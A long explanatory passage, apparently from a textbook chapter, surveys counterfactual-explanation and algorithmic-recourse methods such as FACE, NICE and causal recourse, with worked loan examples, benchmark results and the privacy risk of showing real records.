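A counterfactual can be common in the data, or even be a real person's complete record, and still be out of reach for the person who receives it. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a life-insurance applicant with a severe disability who is told that doing more sport would have led to acceptance. Many people do a lot of sport, so the counterfactual is plausible, but this applicant cannot act on it. FACE looks for a real record that the applicant might reach in small steps, each leading to another real record.

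### Plausible but out of reach

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, distinguish plausible changes from changes a person can make. The data may well contain someone who resembles a refused applicant but has a higher credit score, which makes the higher score plausible. But people cannot raise their credit score directly, because it changes only as a result of other things, such as salary and savings. They can change their bank balance directly, and race cannot change at all.

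Neither choosing a real record nor changing only one feature ensures that the applicant can act on the counterfactual. The nearest accepted neighbour may be of the other sex or ten years younger. The computed counterfactual in the loan example changes only years in the job, which the applicant can increase only by waiting.

The gap between the two properties can be large. In *FACEGroup*, Fragkathoulas et al. (2024) built a network of real records and checked whether counterfactuals from other methods had at least one permitted connection to it. On US census data, 85% of counterfactuals from the GLOBE-CE method passed when they only had to be close to a record, but 0.24% passed when they also had to follow the rules about which features may change. FACEGroup itself scored 100% in both settings, as expected, because it builds its explanations from such a network.

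Actionability also depends on facts that the data may not contain. De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, describe a borrower whose monthly expenses are high because of a recent illness. Advice to spend less would suit the average customer but not this one, and the bank's profile wouldn't show this.

### How FACE finds a route

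Poyiadzi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual should lie in a dense region and that a dense path should connect it to the query. Their example is a low-skilled mortgage applicant who would have to double their salary, which may be hard without first gaining skills. The method works as follows:

1. Treat every record, including the query, as a node in a graph.
2. Connect two records if the distance between them is at most ε and the change from one to the other is permitted. Rules can forbid a change of sex, for example, or allow age only to rise, which makes some connections one-way. (The published pseudocode gets this condition wrong and would connect every forbidden pair. The paper's text describes it correctly.)
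3. Give each connection a cost that rises with its length and falls with the density of the data around its midpoint.
4. Mark the possible endpoints. These are the records that the model puts in the desired class with enough confidence and that lie in a dense enough region.
5. Find the cheapest route from the query to any endpoint with Dijkstra's algorithm, which keeps extending the cheapest route found so far. The record at the end of the route is the counterfactual.

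The confidence threshold protects the applicant as well as the lender, because someone who follows advice based on a low-confidence prediction may get the loan and then default on it.

In their experiments, Poyiadzi and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the density p, so the cost of a connection between records xᵢ and xⱼ is:

cost = −ln p((xᵢ + xⱼ)/2) × distance(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Suppose the lender from the earlier examples adds three new people, A, B and C, to its records. Distances are again in MADs, and ε is 3.

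| | Income | Savings | Years in job | Loan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 32,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 15,000 | 9 |
| A | 32,000 | 11,000 | 1 | 15,000 | 27 |
| B | 42,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 18,000 | 13 |
| C | 42,000 | 5,000 | 4 | 18,000 | 28 |

A is the nearest accepted applicant, at a distance of 3. Few people on such an income save so much after a year in a job, so the density halfway to A is only 0.05. C is 4 MADs away, too far for one step, but B lies 2 MADs from both the query and C, and the density along the route through B is 0.3.

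| Route | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Query → A | 3 × 3.00 | 8.99 |
| Query → B → C | 2 × 1.20 + 2 × 1.20 | 4.82 |

FACE therefore returns C, although A is closer. The route makes some sense as a plan, since the applicant would first find a better-paid job, then stay in it for three years and save a little. If the applicant cannot wait that long, the lender can forbid changes to years in the job, which removes the connection between B and C, so FACE returns A instead. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest storing a general graph and deleting the connections that each person can't or won't follow, such as those that require a divorce.

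The route also has the applicant borrow 3,000 more, which lowers the score by 6 points. This change is included only because B and C asked for larger loans. FACE returns a complete record, so it includes every difference between the two people, even those that don't help.

The trade-off between length and density can depend on the units of measurement. If the lender measured income and savings in units a tenth of the size, every density would be 100 times lower, but distances in MADs would stay the same. The direct route would then have a cost of 22.8 and the route through B a cost of 23.2, so FACE would choose A. Densities above 1 make the cost negative, and Dijkstra's algorithm requires costs of zero or more. The published algorithm assumes an estimator that returns values between 0 and 1. Two other versions of the graph avoid density estimation by using the distances between neighbouring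 records to infer how sparse a region is.

### Is a route through other people's records a plan?

The original evidence for FACE is limited. Poyiadzi and colleagues tested it on a toy dataset and on images of handwritten digits, but not on loan applications, medical records or any other real table. In the digit test, FACE found routes from two images of a zero to an eight through intermediate shapes.

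The results of the toy experiment also depended heavily on the settings. With two neighbours per record and a short maximum step, FACE found no counterfactual. With four neighbours and a slightly longer step, it found a good one, and with ten neighbours and a much longer step, it found a bad one. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe starting with strict settings and relaxing them until a counterfactual appears, as a user would in practice. Anyone can see in a plot of toy data when the settings have become too loose, but nobody can see this in data with 20 features.

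A deeper objection is that a dense route may not be one that people take. The records describe different people at roughly one time, not one person over several years. People with B's and C's profiles exist, but C may have earned 42,000 from the start, and perhaps nobody has ever moved from B's position to C's. People may also take routes where the data are sparse. A promotion raises a salary overnight, so few records will show the values in between, even if promotions are common. Data that follow the same people over time could test whether dense routes are the ones people take. Poyiadzi and colleagues left that comparison to future work.

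FACE can also fail people with unusual profiles. If no other record lies within ε of the applicant's, the applicant has no route, and raising ε for everyone would allow larger, less realistic jumps. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) mentions that choosing only from existing records also limits how varied the counterfactuals can be.

The graph can also take up too much memory. According to *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza, 2025), the memory needed grows with the square of the number of records and would reach about 80 gigabytes for 100,000 records. This assumes that the graph stores every pair of records. Connecting each record to only its 50 nearest neighbours would leave at most 5 million connections instead of about 5 billion, but it might leave some people without a route.

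### Local graphs and planned paths

LocalFACE, introduced in *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (Small, Clark and colleagues, 2023), avoids building the whole graph. Starting at the query, it searches only the nearest neighbours, moves towards one that is close and has a high predicted chance of the desired outcome, and repeats this until the prediction changes. It then builds a small graph from records between the query and this endpoint and finds the path with the lowest total edge weight. Distant records can still be connected if the density along the line between them is high enough.

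The search can include points that are not in the records, as long as they stay within ε of them. The endpoint may therefore be a generated counterfactual, even though the intermediate points are real people's records.

Small and colleagues tested LocalFACE on real tabular data, using a random forest that predicts whether intensive-care patients are ready for discharge. The records came from a hospital in Bristol and a US database. LocalFACE found a route for all 2,806 test patients, in less than half a second on average. One route for a feverish patient on a ventilator consisted of lowering the patient's temperature and taking them off the ventilator, which matches what doctors would aim for.

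Another route shows that a chain of real patients may not be a possible history for one patient. A consultant had successfully discharged this patient, but the model predicted that they were not ready. Along the route to a "ready" prediction, the time already spent in intensive care became shorter, which is impossible. The patient also came off mechanical ventilation and then, at the sixth step, briefly had the breathing tube put back in. This happens to real patients, but no doctor would plan it as a step towards discharge.

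Small and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can shorten a stay that has already happened, but suggest that the result could still prompt a useful thought, such as that the patient would have counted as ready on day 3. The constraints were loose. Sex had to stay the same, but age could differ by about 25 years in either direction and length of stay by almost 12 days. They did not measure whether the routes helped clinicians, and they too left the comparison with patients' actual recoveries to future work.

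Valero-Leal and colleagues use the records only to learn a density model. Their method, DAACE, then plans a path through the whole feature space, avoiding sparse regions as a robot avoids obstacles. The path consists of straight lines with up to three bends, though one was usually enough. DAACE minimizes the negative log-density added up along the entire path, instead of only at midpoints, by using a genetic algorithm to improve a population of 100 candidate paths.

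A comparison of DAACE and FACE used 15 datasets resampled from known densities, so each path's true density-weighted length could be calculated. DAACE found shorter paths by this measure, even when FACE used the true density and DAACE had to learn it. This is partly because DAACE can bend a path anywhere, whereas FACE had to choose points from a random sample of 1,000 records. DAACE also minimises this same length, so the comparison cannot show that people would find its paths easier to follow.

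BayesACE, a version of DAACE, estimates density with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which features depend on which. It is easier to inspect but gave mixed results, doing better than FACE when the penalty for sparse regions was light and worse when it was heavy. Valero-Leal and colleagues also used BayesACE to suggest ways of improving environmental quality in US counties. For Los Angeles, its path involved a decline in the county's sociodemographic index, while FACE's involved a slight rise, or a decline when the penalty was higher. All the data came from one period, so they cannot show what would happen if the county adopted either set of policies.

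Hamer, Perello and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Steps to Success*, give the applicant a direction instead of a complete route. Their method, StEP, sorts the records into clusters and calculates one direction for each:

direction = Σ α(distance between x′ and x) × (x′ − x)

The sum is over the accepted records x′ in the cluster, and α usually gives closer records more weight. An applicant might learn that raising both their credit score and their bank balance would move them towards one group of accepted customers. They make whatever change they can, return with their new values, and get new directions if the model still refuses them. Each new calculation starts from the applicant's current values, so the plan doesn't rely on a chain of other people's records, but it still assumes that the applicant can move towards accepted people.

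### Rules about what can change

A lender can also state directly what a person can change, without looking for real cases at all. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing features they can act on. For a person with features x, their method solves this problem:

minimise cost(a; x) such that f(x + a) is the desired decision and a is in A(x)

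Here a is a set of changes, and A(x) contains all the changes this person could make. The rules for A(x) can keep age fixed, allow education only to rise, or require the number of credit cards to be whole. The method gives each feature a grid of permitted values and uses an integer-programming solver to search for the lowest-cost combination. In the experiments, this took less than a tenth of a second per person.

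The solver can also prove that no permitted change would work. Suppose the refused applicant in the loan example cannot change their income or wait, can save at most 3,000 more, and needs to borrow at least 14,000. Their best possible score is 32 + 10 + 3 − 28 = 17, which is below 20, so they have no recourse under those limits.

FACE can't give such a proof, since it may find no route only because the data lack a suitable person. Ustun and colleagues make the same objection to Wachter's method, which they describe as allowing only changes that occur between training records, but Wachter's search has no such restriction.

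The proofs make it possible to audit a model before using it to make decisions. Ustun and colleagues trained several logistic regression models on data from 30,000 credit-card customers. The models had similar error rates, but some left part of the population with no way to get approved. The cause was a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan, which nobody can undo. A lender could replace it with one that records only recent defaults.

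A second audit measured how difficult recourse was. The researchers trained one model on people of all ages and another only on people aged 35 or older. They then calculated how many percentiles each refused person would have to move within the population on at least one feature to reverse the decision. The median young adult would have to move 14 percentiles under the first model and 66 under the second.

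These guarantees apply only to linear models and others that can be rewritten as linear. For a neural network, a local linear approximation may find a useful change but cannot prove that no useful change exists. The guarantees also depend on the limits someone sets for each feature. Poyiadzi and colleagues add that the method ignores density, so it can recommend a combination of values that nobody has.

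Listing changes one feature at a time can also miss connections between features. *FCx* includes rules that link features, like the one on education and age that Mothilal and colleagues suggested. It also adds softer constraints from an algorithm that tests which features remain related after accounting for others. Such rules can exclude impossible combinations, but they do not calculate how an action affects a person's other features.

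### What follows from an action

Karimi and colleagues model those effects. In their example, a model grants a loan when salary + 5 × balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000 is $25,000 short. The applicant saves 30% of their salary, so a raise also increases their balance.

| Action | Salary | Balance | Salary + 5 × balance |
|---|---|---|---|
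| None | 75,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 |
| Raise the balance only | 75,000 | 30,000 | 225,000 |
| Raise the salary, balance stays fixed | 100,000 | 25,000 | 225,000 |
| Raise the salary and keep saving 30% | 85,000 | 28,000 | 225,000 |

A standard counterfactual treats the features as independent and would require a raise of $25,000. Taking the savings into account, $10,000 is enough. The calculation has three steps:

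1. Work out what is particular to this person. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so $2,500 of the balance comes from elsewhere.
2. Apply the action by setting the salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on it. The new balance is 30% of $85,000 plus the same $2,500, which makes $28,000.

The method then looks for the action that takes the least effort, rather than the closest counterfactual. The row with a salary of $85,000 is further from the person's current position than the row where only the balance is higher, but by the researchers' measure it takes about half the effort to reach.

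A counterfactual can also fail when changing one feature changes another. Rice growers might learn that a field at a higher altitude would improve the predicted yield. But higher fields are colder, and once the lower temperature is taken into account, the prediction may not change.

On German credit data, the closest counterfactual for a 32-year-old man required him to wait six years. The causal method suggested waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 to 22 months. This required 42% less effort. Across 50 people, the standard recommendations required on average 39% more effort than the causal ones with logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. These reductions assume the causal model is right. Karimi and colleagues drew its diagram themselves and estimated its equations by linear regression on the same kind of data that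 FACE uses, so the causal method also has the problem of using differences between people to predict how one person would change.

No amount of data fully solves this problem. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove that if an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee its result without knowing the true equations. They construct two causal models with three features that produce identical data, even in randomised experiments. For a person with the values 1, 0 and 0, changing the first feature to 0 leaves the third at 0 in one model but raises it to K, any positive whole number, in the other. A lender could not tell from data which model is true, and its decision might depend on the third value.

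They therefore look for actions that are likely to succeed, using two methods. The first averages over many possible equations. The second estimates the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant, which needs no assumption about the form of the equations. Real cases are useful again here, as evidence about what an action does rather than as the explanation. Both methods still need a correct diagram of which features affect which. On artificial and partly artificial loan data, they gave more reliable recommendations than methods based on a single estimate of the equations.

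Even with correct effects, the plan calculated to take the least effort may not be the easiest for the applicant. FACE and the integer program both accept custom estimates of effort, but few people can say in numbers how much harder it is to change jobs than to move house. De Toni and colleagues instead show the person a few possible plans, ask which they prefer, and update the estimates after each answer. In their experiments, a few questions led to plans that took the person up to 50% less effort than plans that ignored individual preferences.

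The world can also change while the applicant is following the advice. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) shows that trends and uncertainty about the future can invalidate recommendations, even those designed to be robust, and that a model fitted to historical data can partly correct for this. In the simulations in *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023), people who acted on their recommendations also competed with each other and with newcomers for the favourable outcome, and the advice stayed reliable only under a few specific settings. A lender that can fund only a fixed number of loans may refuse an applicant who did everything the counterfactual described, unless it has agreed to honour the counterfactual's terms for a set time, as Wachter and colleagues proposed.

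## NICE: starting from a real case and changing less

FACE returns another person's complete record, including the differences that don't help change the prediction. NICE (Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations) also starts from a real record, but it copies only as many values as it needs to change the prediction. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens presented the method in *NICE*, a 2021 preprint published in a journal in 2024.

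NICE was designed for organisations to use on live decisions. US law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, so a method that can explain only some refusals is of little use to them. Belgian customs process about 9.5 declarations a second, and officers who check many high-risk shipments a minute can't wait long for each explanation.

### Copying one value at a time

NICE works as follows:

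1. Find the record closest to the query among those that the model puts in the other class and classifies correctly.
2. List the features on which the query and this neighbour differ.
3. For each listed feature, make a candidate row by copying the neighbour's value into the current row, which at the start is the query. Run the candidates through the model and keep the one with the highest reward.
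4. If the model's prediction for that row differs from its prediction for the query, return the row. Otherwise remove the copied feature from the list and repeat step 3 from the new row.

Users choose the reward. The sparsity version, NICE(spars), rewards the change that moves the model's score furthest towards the other class. Each round changes one more feature, so choosing the largest moves should reach the boundary in few rounds. NICE(prox) divides that gain in score by the distance the change adds. NICE(plaus) multiplies the gain by the drop in autoencoder error, one of the plausibility measures described earlier. NICE(none) stops after step 1 and returns the neighbour's complete record.

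In the loan example, the accepted applicant with a score of 38 is the neighbour, assuming this person repaid the loan. The refused applicant scores 9 and needs 20.

| Value copied from the neighbour | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2, with years in job already copied |
|---|---|---|
| Income (38,000) | 15 | 24 |
| Savings (6,000) | 17 | **26** |
| Years in job (4) | **18** | – |
| Loan (12,000) | 15 | 24 |

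NICE(spars) first copies years in the job. That isn't enough to change the decision, so it also copies savings, which changes it. NICE(prox) also begins with years in the job. In the second round, income and the loan tie, each adding 8 points per MAD, while savings adds only 6. The published algorithm breaks the tie by keeping whichever feature comes first in the list, here income.

| | Query | Computed by Wachter's search | NICE(prox) | NICE(spars) | NICE(none): the real neighbour |
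|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 32,000 | 32,000 | **38,000** | 32,000 | **38,000** |
| Savings | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | **6,000** | **6,000** |
| Years in job | 1 | **4.67** | **4** | **4** | **4** |
| Loan requested | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | **12,000** |
| Score | 9 | 20 | 24 | 26 | 38 |
| MAD distance | 0 | 1.22 | 1.75 | 2.33 | 3.83 |

Both mixed rows lie between the computed point and the real neighbour. They can't match the computed point's distance because the neighbour had been in the job for 4 years and NICE can't test 4.67 years.

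In Brughmans and colleagues' example from the US census data, the model predicted that a 52-year-old saleswoman working 60 hours a week earned less than $50,000. Her nearest correctly classified neighbour was 54, worked 50 hours, had a capital gain of $5,178 and matched her on everything else. NICE(spars) and NICE(prox) copied only the capital gain. NICE(plaus) copied the age too, probably because people with large capital gains tend to be older.

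The neighbour matched her on every categorical feature, which the distance formula makes more likely. NICE divides a numerical difference by the feature's range in the training data and counts any difference in category as 1. A different occupation therefore counts as much as the gap between the smallest and largest incomes in the data. Unlike the MAD, the range is sensitive to outliers, so one person with very large savings can make ordinary differences in savings count for little.

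### Why it always finds an answer

If NICE copies every differing value, the row becomes the neighbour's own record, which the model has already put in the other class, so the search always succeeds by the last round. It also needs few calls to the model, since with d differing features it checks at most d(d + 1)/2 rows. In the loan example the maximum is 10 rows, and the search stops after 7.

The guarantee holds only if the data contain at least one correctly classified record with the desired prediction, as Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025) point out in *counterfactuals*, a paper about an R package. If the model refuses everybody, NICE has no starting point. Restrictions on what may change can also break the guarantee. If the applicant's age has to stay fixed, a neighbour of a different age no longer ensures success, because the search cannot copy the neighbour's age and the prediction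 may depend on it.

NICE may not find the answer with the fewest changes, because it picks the best single change in each round and can miss two features that help only in combination. Suppose a guarantor and a property deed together add 10 points but neither adds anything alone, and a phone number adds 1. An applicant who is 10 points short needs only the guarantor and the deed, but NICE(spars) would copy the phone number first and end up with three changes.

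The rule about correct classification applies to the neighbour but not to the mixed row. In the three-tree forest from the discussion of Laugel's test, the query had an income of 32,000 and savings of 7,000, and one tree accepted it. Suppose the neighbour has an income of 61,000 and savings of 8,500. If NICE copies the neighbour's income into the query, all three trees accept the row. If it copies the savings instead, two trees accept it, but only because the row lands in the pocket that no real applicant supports. NICE(spars) copies the income because that gains more votes. NICE(prox) copies the savings because that changes the query by only 0.5 MADs, compared with 3.6 for the income.

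One problem with the plausibility reward is that it can favour changes that do less to alter the prediction. Brughmans and colleagues expect most mixed rows to have a higher autoencoder error than either of the real rows, which makes the second factor in the product negative. Suppose two changes both raise the error by 0.1, but the first moves the score by 0.5 and the second by 0.1. Their rewards are −0.05 and −0.01, so the second change ranks higher. NICE(plaus) may then need more rounds, and each round brings the row closer to the real neighbour. This could partly explain why it did better than NICE(spars) on every plausibility measure in the benchmark.

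### Ten methods on forty datasets

The benchmark in *NICE* used 40 public datasets with two classes and at least 500 records each. For every dataset, the researchers trained a neural network and a random forest, drew 200 test cases, and ran ten counterfactual methods on each case for both models, making 160,000 attempts in total. They ranked the methods on every case from 1 (best) to 10 and averaged the ranks.

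Two of the other methods also start from real people. The What-If Tool, an interactive program for inspecting models, returns the closest record that the model puts in the other class. It differs from NICE(none) in two ways: it does not require the model to have classified that record correctly, and it scales numerical differences by the standard deviation instead of the range. The case-based method is Keane and Smyth's. SEDC, which Fernández-Loría and colleagues use, replaces the query's values with each feature's average or most common value. The results for the neural network were:

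| Method | Where the new values come from | Coverage | Average time | Sparsity rank | Plausibility rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE(none) | One complete real record | 100% | 4 ms | 5.17 | 3.10 |
| What-If Tool | One complete real record | 100% | 6 ms | 5.33 | 3.11 |
| NICE(spars) | One real record, in part | 100% | 15 ms | 1.42 | 4.07 |
| Case-based | Real records, in part | 62.7% | 26 ms | 4.39 | 6.66 |
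| SEDC | Averages | 78.4% | 46 ms | 3.16 | 5.31 |
| DiCE | Optimisation | 70.1% | 131 s | 3.67 | 6.61 |

Complete real records had the best plausibility ranks but were among the worst for sparsity. NICE(spars) had the best sparsity rank of all ten methods and still ranked well ahead of DiCE on plausibility. The abstract of the journal version of *NICE* also reports a trade-off between plausibility and either proximity or sparsity.

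The plausibility test partly builds in an advantage for NICE(none) and the What-If Tool. The researchers trained the autoencoder on the same records that these methods return, so it had already learned to reconstruct them. An alternative measure, the average distance to the five nearest training records, also favours these records, and one of the five distances is zero unless the calculation excludes the record itself. These results confirm that real records resemble the data, but they can't show how much more realistic a person would find them.

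The ranks also mix quality with coverage, because a method that finds no counterfactual gets the worst rank for that query. A method that came last on 37.3% of queries and first on all the others would average about 4.4. That is almost exactly the case-based method's sparsity rank, so the rank probably reflects the queries it missed more than the counterfactuals it found. Its coverage was far below the 94% that Keane and Smyth reported for five datasets, which supports the earlier doubts about that figure. With the random forest, coverage fell to 48.3%.

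For the random forest, DiCE took over half an hour per query on average, compared with 0.6 seconds for NICE(spars). Brughmans and colleagues ran DiCE without access to the model's gradients so that all ten methods had the same information, and they note that gradients could have made it faster.

The comparison between SEDC and NICE(spars) isolates the effect of the real record better than any other in the table. Both methods use the same reward and copy one value at a time, but SEDC inserts averages and NICE(spars) inserts a real person's values. Using the real values raised coverage from 78.4% to 100% and improved both ranks. Coverage differs because SEDC, after replacing every value, ends at the average case, which the model always puts in the same class. SEDC can therefore always explain predictions of the opposite class, but it may fail for the rest.

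For GeCo, a genetic algorithm, coverage in the preprint's text is 32.4% with the neural network and 35.5% with the forest, but in its tables it is 49.4% and 39.4%. Anyone quoting these figures should check the journal article.

### When the lender changes its model

An applicant may spend a year following a counterfactual, only to find that the lender has replaced its model. If the lender in the loan example keeps its formula but raises the threshold from 20 to 25, the computed point (score 20) and the NICE(prox) row (24) no longer pass, while the NICE(spars) row (26) and the real neighbour (38) still do. The neighbour's wide margin makes it harder to reach, but also a safer target if the threshold rises.

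Brughmans and colleagues tested this by checking each counterfactual for one classifier against their other classifier, trained on the same data.

| Method | Found for the neural network, also valid for the forest | Found for the forest, also valid for the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| NICE(none) | 94.3% | 80.9% |
| What-If Tool | 85.6% | 78.7% |
| NICE(plaus) | 81.3% | 69.6% |
| NICE(spars) | 68.3% | 64.4% |
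| DiCE | 54.9% | 76.0% |
| SEDC | 45.6% | 50.3% |
| Case-based | 43.4% | 40.4% |

Complete real records did best in both directions, but when the models swapped roles, their lead over DiCE shrank from 39 percentage points to 5, and DiCE overtook NICE(spars). How much safety a real record adds therefore depends heavily on which model replaces which.

NICE(none) and the What-If Tool both return complete records and measure distance in similar ways, so the gap between them in the first column suggests that it matters whether a record is correctly classified, as well as whether it is real. If the neural network misclassifies a record, its prediction contradicts the record's actual outcome, and a second model trained on the same outcome is likely to reject the record as a counterfactual.

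This reasoning also casts some doubt on the 94.3%. Random forests often reproduce the outcomes of nearly all their training records. NICE(none) returns one of those records and requires its outcome to match the desired class, so the forest may predict that class largely because it has memorised the record. The second column fits this explanation. If the forest classifies almost all its training records correctly, NICE's extra requirement excludes very few of them, and the two methods should perform about equally, as they did. A fairer test would train the second model on different data, because a lender's model retrained on new applicants would not have memorised the old records.

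DiCE's 76.0% is higher than its coverage for the forest, 63.3%, so the percentages apparently leave out queries for which a method found no counterfactual. If so, only about 48% of all queries got a DiCE counterfactual that worked for both models, compared with 80.9% for NICE(none).

### Tests by other researchers

Dandl and colleagues compared NICE and the What-If method with MOC, a genetic algorithm that optimizes validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility together. They used six datasets, five types of model and ten queries per dataset. The What-If method's counterfactuals, which are real records, again changed the most features and were furthest from the query. NICE's counterfactuals were on average closer to the training data than MOC's, but they changed more features and were often further from the query. On a combined measure of proximity, sparsity and plausibility, MOC ranked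 first and NICE was a close second.

Several of the researchers had also developed MOC, and the comparison puts NICE at a disadvantage. MOC returns a set of counterfactuals for each query. To get a set from NICE as well, Dandl and colleagues let it keep copying values after the prediction had changed, until it had rebuilt the neighbour's record. The later rows necessarily differ from the query on more features than the row the original method would have returned. The extra copying also made NICE about twice as slow as MOC on data with 100 features, where it may have to check 5,050 rows for each reward.

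DisCERN, a case-based method mentioned earlier, is the method most similar to NICE. *How close is too close?* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that, like NICE, copies values from the nearest unlike neighbour until the prediction changes. NICE decides what to copy next after each round, whereas DisCERN ranks all the features by importance at the start and copies them in that order. The best ranking came from integrated gradients, a technique that adds up the model's slope for each feature along a straight line, here between the neighbour and the query. With the lender's formula, integrated gradients gives years in the job a weight of 9, savings 8, and income and the loan 6 each. DisCERN would therefore copy years and then savings, and return the same row as NICE(spars).

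Wijekoon and colleagues compared the two methods and DiCE on five datasets. Validity here is the share of queries for which a method found a counterfactual with the desired prediction. Total change is the number of changed features multiplied by the average size of the changes.

| Dataset | Validity: DisCERN | Validity: NICE | Validity: DiCE | Total change: DisCERN | Total change: NICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
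| Loan | 100% | 97.7% | 99.2% | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Income | 100% | 92.5% | 92.6% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Credit card | 100% | 85.1% | 81.0% | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer risk | 100% | 82.6% | 100% | 2.01 | 2.28 |
| Intensive care | 100% | 82.4% | 33.8% | 1.39 | 3.23 |

NICE's validity should also have been 100%. Wijekoon and colleagues suggest that it may have failed to reach the desired class in datasets with more than two classes, but only the cancer dataset has three. The other shortfalls probably come from the software or how the experiment connected it to the models, since the algorithm can't fail when a suitable neighbour exists. The figures are therefore weak evidence against NICE, but they are a useful warning that a theoretical guarantee may not hold in practice.

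They also tried replacing the real neighbour with a closer, artificial one on the straight line between the neighbour and the query. In the loan example, the score reaches 20 at 38% of the way from the query to the neighbour, with an income of 34,276, savings of 3,517, 2.14 years in the job and a loan of 13,862. The distance to the query falls from 3.83 to 1.45, but copying any three of these values leaves the score below 20, so all four features have to change. In the experiments, too, the changes were smaller but affected more features. The result is also no longer a mixture of real values, since the data may not contain anyone with an income of 34,276.

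### Realistic values in a larger benchmark

In *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*, Mazzine and Martens (2021) ran ten methods on 22 datasets and checked whether the counterfactuals they produced were possible. Martens is also one of NICE's developers, but the study included neither NICE nor a method that returns complete real records. Its results therefore cover only the alternatives, tested on neural networks with each method's default settings.

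The checks were basic. Numerical values had to stay within the range in the data, and a person could have only one value for each categorical feature, such as blood type. Three datasets also had formulas linking their features. In a breast cancer dataset, for example, the area of a cell nucleus had to equal π times the square of its radius.

CADEX, a gradient-based method that uses no training data, had the best coverage. It found valid counterfactuals for 90% of the 3,925 queries, but only 66% of the queries got one that also passed the checks. No other method exceeded 33%. On datasets that mix numbers and categories, DiCE's coverage fell from 90% to at most 11%. Growing Spheres found by far the closest counterfactuals overall, but 77% of them were unrealistic, largely because it treats categories as continuous numbers.

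A complete real record would pass all of these checks, apart from errors in the data, because the dataset defines what counts as realistic. The nearest unlike neighbour would therefore have had full coverage in both versions of the test, as long as the network put at least one record in each class. NICE's mixed rows would have passed the range and category checks but might have failed the formula checks. For example, if NICE copied a nucleus's area but left its radius unchanged, the resulting nucleus couldn't exist.

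Methods that don't start from real records can also guarantee full coverage. MACE turns the model into logical formulas and searches for a solution, which in principle always finds a counterfactual if one exists. Brughmans and colleagues list it as the only other method with such a guarantee among those they considered, but they left it out of their benchmark because its code was incompatible with their setup. Mazzine and Martens included it in their test of ten methods, where its coverage was below CADEX's 90%. The implementation fell short of the algorithm's theoretical guarantee, as NICE's did in the DisCERN experiments.

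### Returning the neighbour unchanged

Some researchers still skip the copying and use the nearest unlike neighbour as the counterfactual. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* detects images unlike those a network has learned from by measuring how far each image is from its counterfactuals. It uses both NICE and the plain neighbour because they are fast. NICE separated familiar from unfamiliar images better on one collection (93.5% against 91.3%, where guessing scores 50%), but the plain neighbour did better on another (97.1% against 95.3%). Changing fewer features matters less here because the detector needs only a distance.

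For tabular data, *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* examines when the plain neighbour is close enough to be useful. With the measure of class overlap that gave the clearest results, the neighbour was closer to the query where the classes overlapped more, with rank correlations between overlap and distance from −0.45 to −0.89 across ten datasets. However, that measure is based on the classes of the query's nearest neighbours, so it will be high whenever a record of another class is close by. With a measure based on the average uncertainty of the individual trees in a random forest, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to 0.30, and two were positive.

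The researchers propose showing the neighbour only to people in regions where the classes overlap. Where the classes are well separated, they would list the most important features instead, and where there is too little data, they would give neither explanation. An applicant whom the lender refuses by a wide margin would get a list of features. Fernández-Loría and colleagues showed that such a list does not show what would have changed the decision. NICE would still give that applicant a counterfactual, though it might have to copy most of the neighbour's record.

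## The privacy cost of showing someone else's record

When a lender explains a refusal by showing the nearest accepted applicant's record, it discloses that applicant's data to a stranger. *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations* (Goethals, Sörensen and Martens, 2022) showed that the stranger may be able to work out whose record it is, and called this an explanation linkage attack.

### Recognising the person behind the record

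Goethals's doctoral thesis, *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society* (2024), contains the full study and illustrates the attack with a lender's training set of ten people. Three of the ten are women from Antwerp. Lisa, a new applicant, lives in Brussels.

| Name | Age | Gender | City | Salary | Relationship | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa (query) | 21 | F | Brussels | $50,000 | Single | Refused |
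| Fiona | 24 | F | Antwerp | $60,000 | Single | Accepted |
| Ingrid | 26 | F | Antwerp | $60,000 | Single | Refused |
| Gina | 27 | F | Antwerp | $80,000 | Married | Accepted |

Lisa's nearest accepted neighbour is Fiona. The lender leaves out Fiona's name and tells Lisa that she would have received the loan if she were three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more. Lisa adds these differences to her own data and gets a 24-year-old woman in Antwerp who earns $60,000. Only Fiona has that age, gender and city, so Lisa now knows what Fiona earns. She also knows from the omission of relationship status that Fiona is single like her, because a complete real record must match the query on every feature the explanation leaves out.

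Age, gender and city are quasi-identifiers, which are facts that other people may know and that together can single someone out. Salary and relationship status are private attributes. Goethals cites a finding from 2000 that 87% of people in the US have a unique combination of postcode, gender and date of birth.

Goethals assumes that the attacker already has the names and quasi-identifiers of everyone in the dataset. A voter list could supply ages and addresses, but it would not show who had applied to this lender, and the real Antwerp has many 24-year-old women. The attack is more realistic if Lisa already knows that Fiona is a customer, or if the record includes something as precise as a date of birth.

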